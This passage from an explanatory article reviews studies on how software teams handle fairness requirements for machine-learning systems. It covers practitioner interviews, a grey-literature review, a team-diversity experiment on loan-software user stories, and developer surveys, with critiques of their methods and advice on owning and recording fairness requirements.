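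That manager's team was among the most thorough in the study. It discussed fairness in planning meetings, calculated several fairness measures, and wrote model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its results for different groups. The manager still put deadlines first, so good tools and records evidently did not protect the time for fairness work. The manager thought a formal requirement might have protected it, but the study could not check this.

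Only one participant named lack of time when asked what made fairness difficult, perhaps because nobody had told participants to work on it.

Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and suggest that the problem is industry-wide. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With roughly one participant per country, they could have missed large regional differences. Most participants also worked in teams of four to 12, so the results may not apply to big companies with specialist fairness staff. Because people like to appear fair, actual practice could be worse than participants described.

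### What practitioners publish

In another December 2025 study, Nguyen and the same two colleagues reviewed what people write about fairness requirements outside academic journals. They ran four Google searches, took the first 100 results from each, and narrowed these down to 65 articles, such as blog posts and reports. They then sorted 686 passages from the articles by topic.

Of these passages, 202 concerned how teams manage fairness requirements during development. The largest category was model training and ways of reducing bias, with 55 passages, followed by monitoring with 31 and data practices with 30. Nine were about testing. Only 14 were about requirements and policy, even though every search included the word "requirement" or "specification". Those 14 include general statements of principle, so fewer may describe anything that a tester could check.

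Counting articles instead of passages makes the difference smaller. Twenty-three articles discuss training and bias reduction, and ten discuss requirements and policy. One long technical guide can supply many passages, and there are more training methods to describe than ways to write a requirement. The review also covers what people publish, which may differ from what they spend their time on.

The two coders' agreement on these 202 passages was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But one person coded 589 of the 686 passages and the other reviewed them, so the score probably overstates how much they would have agreed if they had worked independently.

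Academic research has a similar imbalance. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) compares work on fairness in software engineering and the human sciences. Of the software engineering articles it covers, two are about how to elicit fairness requirements and at least ten are about toolkits, which are ready-made programs for measuring or reducing bias.

### An experiment on team diversity

*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* looks at an earlier stage, when a team decides which features to build. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues recruited 54 software students and put them in 27 random pairs. Each pair spent about an hour on 24 user stories for an AI system that assesses credit risk and helps approve loans. Three reviewers had classified eight stories as promoting fairness, eight as putting it at risk and eight as neutral. Without seeing these labels, the students rated each story from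 1 (very low priority or do not implement) to 4 (high priority).

Under one story, applicants from low-income neighbourhoods would face extra scrutiny. Under another, the software would consider alternative data about customers with a short credit history.

Afterwards, the students filled in anonymous forms about themselves. The researchers compared the 13 pairs in which at least one person identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 in which both identified as heterosexual.

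| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fair stories rated 4, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky stories rated 1, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of the two rows above, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair stories rated 1 or risky stories rated 4, out of 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs each rejected about one more risky story, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. Overall, they averaged 0.42 more fairness-supporting decisions out of 16. That advantage would have disappeared if the 13 diverse pairs had made six fewer such decisions out of their total of 208. The researchers ran no significance tests and did not report how much the pairs varied, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

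The figures also imply that both groups gave top priority to about the same number of risky stories, roughly 1.4 per pair. The diverse pairs' higher rejection rate came from giving fewer middle ratings.

The paper's title uses the verb "promotes", which claims more than the design can support. After the task, the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because that characteristic happened to divide them into groups of similar size. They had also asked about gender, race, disability and other characteristics, and comparing pairs by one of those might have given a different result. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a mixed team from the effect of its members' views, since a pair of two LGBTQIA+ students would also count as diverse.

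The "errors" are disagreements with the three reviewers. For example, alternative data about a customer might include proxies for ethnicity, so a pair could have had a good reason to reject that story.

On average, the 27 pairs of students rejected nearly five of the eight risky stories but gave top priority to only about two of the eight fair ones. They were better at spotting harmful features than at treating helpful ones as urgent. A team with the same habits might remove postcode from its loan software but never find time to build a way for applicants to appeal.

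### Surveys of fairness practices

Voria, Sellitto and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-aware practices from developers' perspective*, surveyed 155 practitioners about 28 practices, such as balancing the training data. The practices came from *A Catalog of Fairness-Aware Practices in Machine Learning Engineering* (2024), which the same group compiled from research papers and sorted into six stages of development. Respondents rated each practice on its effect on fairness, how often they used it and how much effort it took.

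Practitioners considered all 28 practices relevant and thought the early ones had the most effect. They rated the effort as average to high, and how often they applied the practices as average. This suggests that they see the value of starting early but find the work demanding. However, early work on a machine-learning system usually includes preparing data, so the finding is not only about requirements.

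"Effect" here means the improvement that respondents perceived. Nobody measured the systems they had built, and the catalogue left the practices' impact on fairness measures to future work. The frequency question covered how often respondents were willing to use a practice as well as how often they did, so actual use may be lower than the ratings imply.

An earlier survey by some of the same researchers helps explain why teams put deadlines ahead of fairness. In *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023) report that the 117 professionals they surveyed considered fairness less important than accuracy or security. The researchers call fairness a "second-class quality aspect".

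### Why better requirements remain unproven

The interviews, the review and the 2023 survey all suggest that teams give fairness less attention than other qualities, or consider it late. The interviews and the review also suggest that teams concentrate on data and models and do little to specify fairness in advance. But these sources are not fully independent, because De Souza Santos worked on the interviews, the review and the diversity experiment, and a group at the University of Salerno produced the catalogue and both surveys. Other research groups might ask different questions or sort the answers differently.

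None of these studies shows that a better requirement leads to a fairer system, because none of them followed a requirement through to a finished system's decisions. The interviews and surveys collected people's accounts of their own work, the review counted passages, and the experiment stopped once the students had set their priorities. Comparing existing companies would not be enough either, because a company that writes careful requirements probably also has more money, better data and more lawyers, any of which could explain fairer results.

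A convincing study would give many teams the same data and lending brief, then randomly assign half of them a precise requirement such as F1. The researchers would have to judge the finished systems by more than the measure in F1, because otherwise they would mainly learn that teams do better on a measure when they know it in advance. They could also compare defaults and loan prices between groups, and ask applicants to judge a sample of decisions.

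Such a study would be expensive because each team counts as one observation. Suppose 50% of teams with the vague brief and 80% of teams with the precise one would produce an acceptable system. The researchers would need about 40 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Until someone runs a study like this, the argument for precise requirements is only that a tester cannot check a system against an unwritten requirement and a manager cannot weigh one against a deadline. That is reason enough to write them, though they may not make loans fairer.

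### Owner, timing and record

In the interviews, nine participants said that technical staff or subject experts interpreted the fairness requirements, and only four mentioned managers. Developers need to be involved, but they usually can't postpone a launch. The owner should be someone who can, which is why F1 names the head of consumer lending. A developer or tester can still run the checks and report the results to the owner.

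The team should agree on the groups, the measure and the limit before it trains a model. Many of the interviewed teams instead looked for problems in the data first, then wrote requirements about what they found. This catches real faults, but it carries the same risk as choosing a measure after seeing the results. One participant, who worked on a chatbot, described rewording questions many times and picking the versions that made the chatbot less sensitive to users' characteristics. If the team then tested the chatbot on those same questions, it would probably pass.

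Teams learn some facts only after a project has started. Another participant discovered during a project that AI-generated images were a major concern. A bank might similarly find that far fewer applicants than expected state their ethnicity. The team can then revise the requirement, as long as it records which results it had seen before the change.

The requirement should be in the same system as the team's other requirements, so that it comes up whenever the team plans its work. This may help make fairness work a habit. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), a survey of software practitioners, found that the two main drivers of their adoption of fairness toolkits were habit and the expectation that the tools would be useful.

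The record can be short. It needs the current and earlier wording of the requirement, the person who approved each version, the options they rejected, every test result with the data used, and the problems that remained at launch. One interviewed engineer said they would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness issues were unresolved. If the bank launches with unresolved issues, the owner should sign the list of them and set a date for fixing each one.
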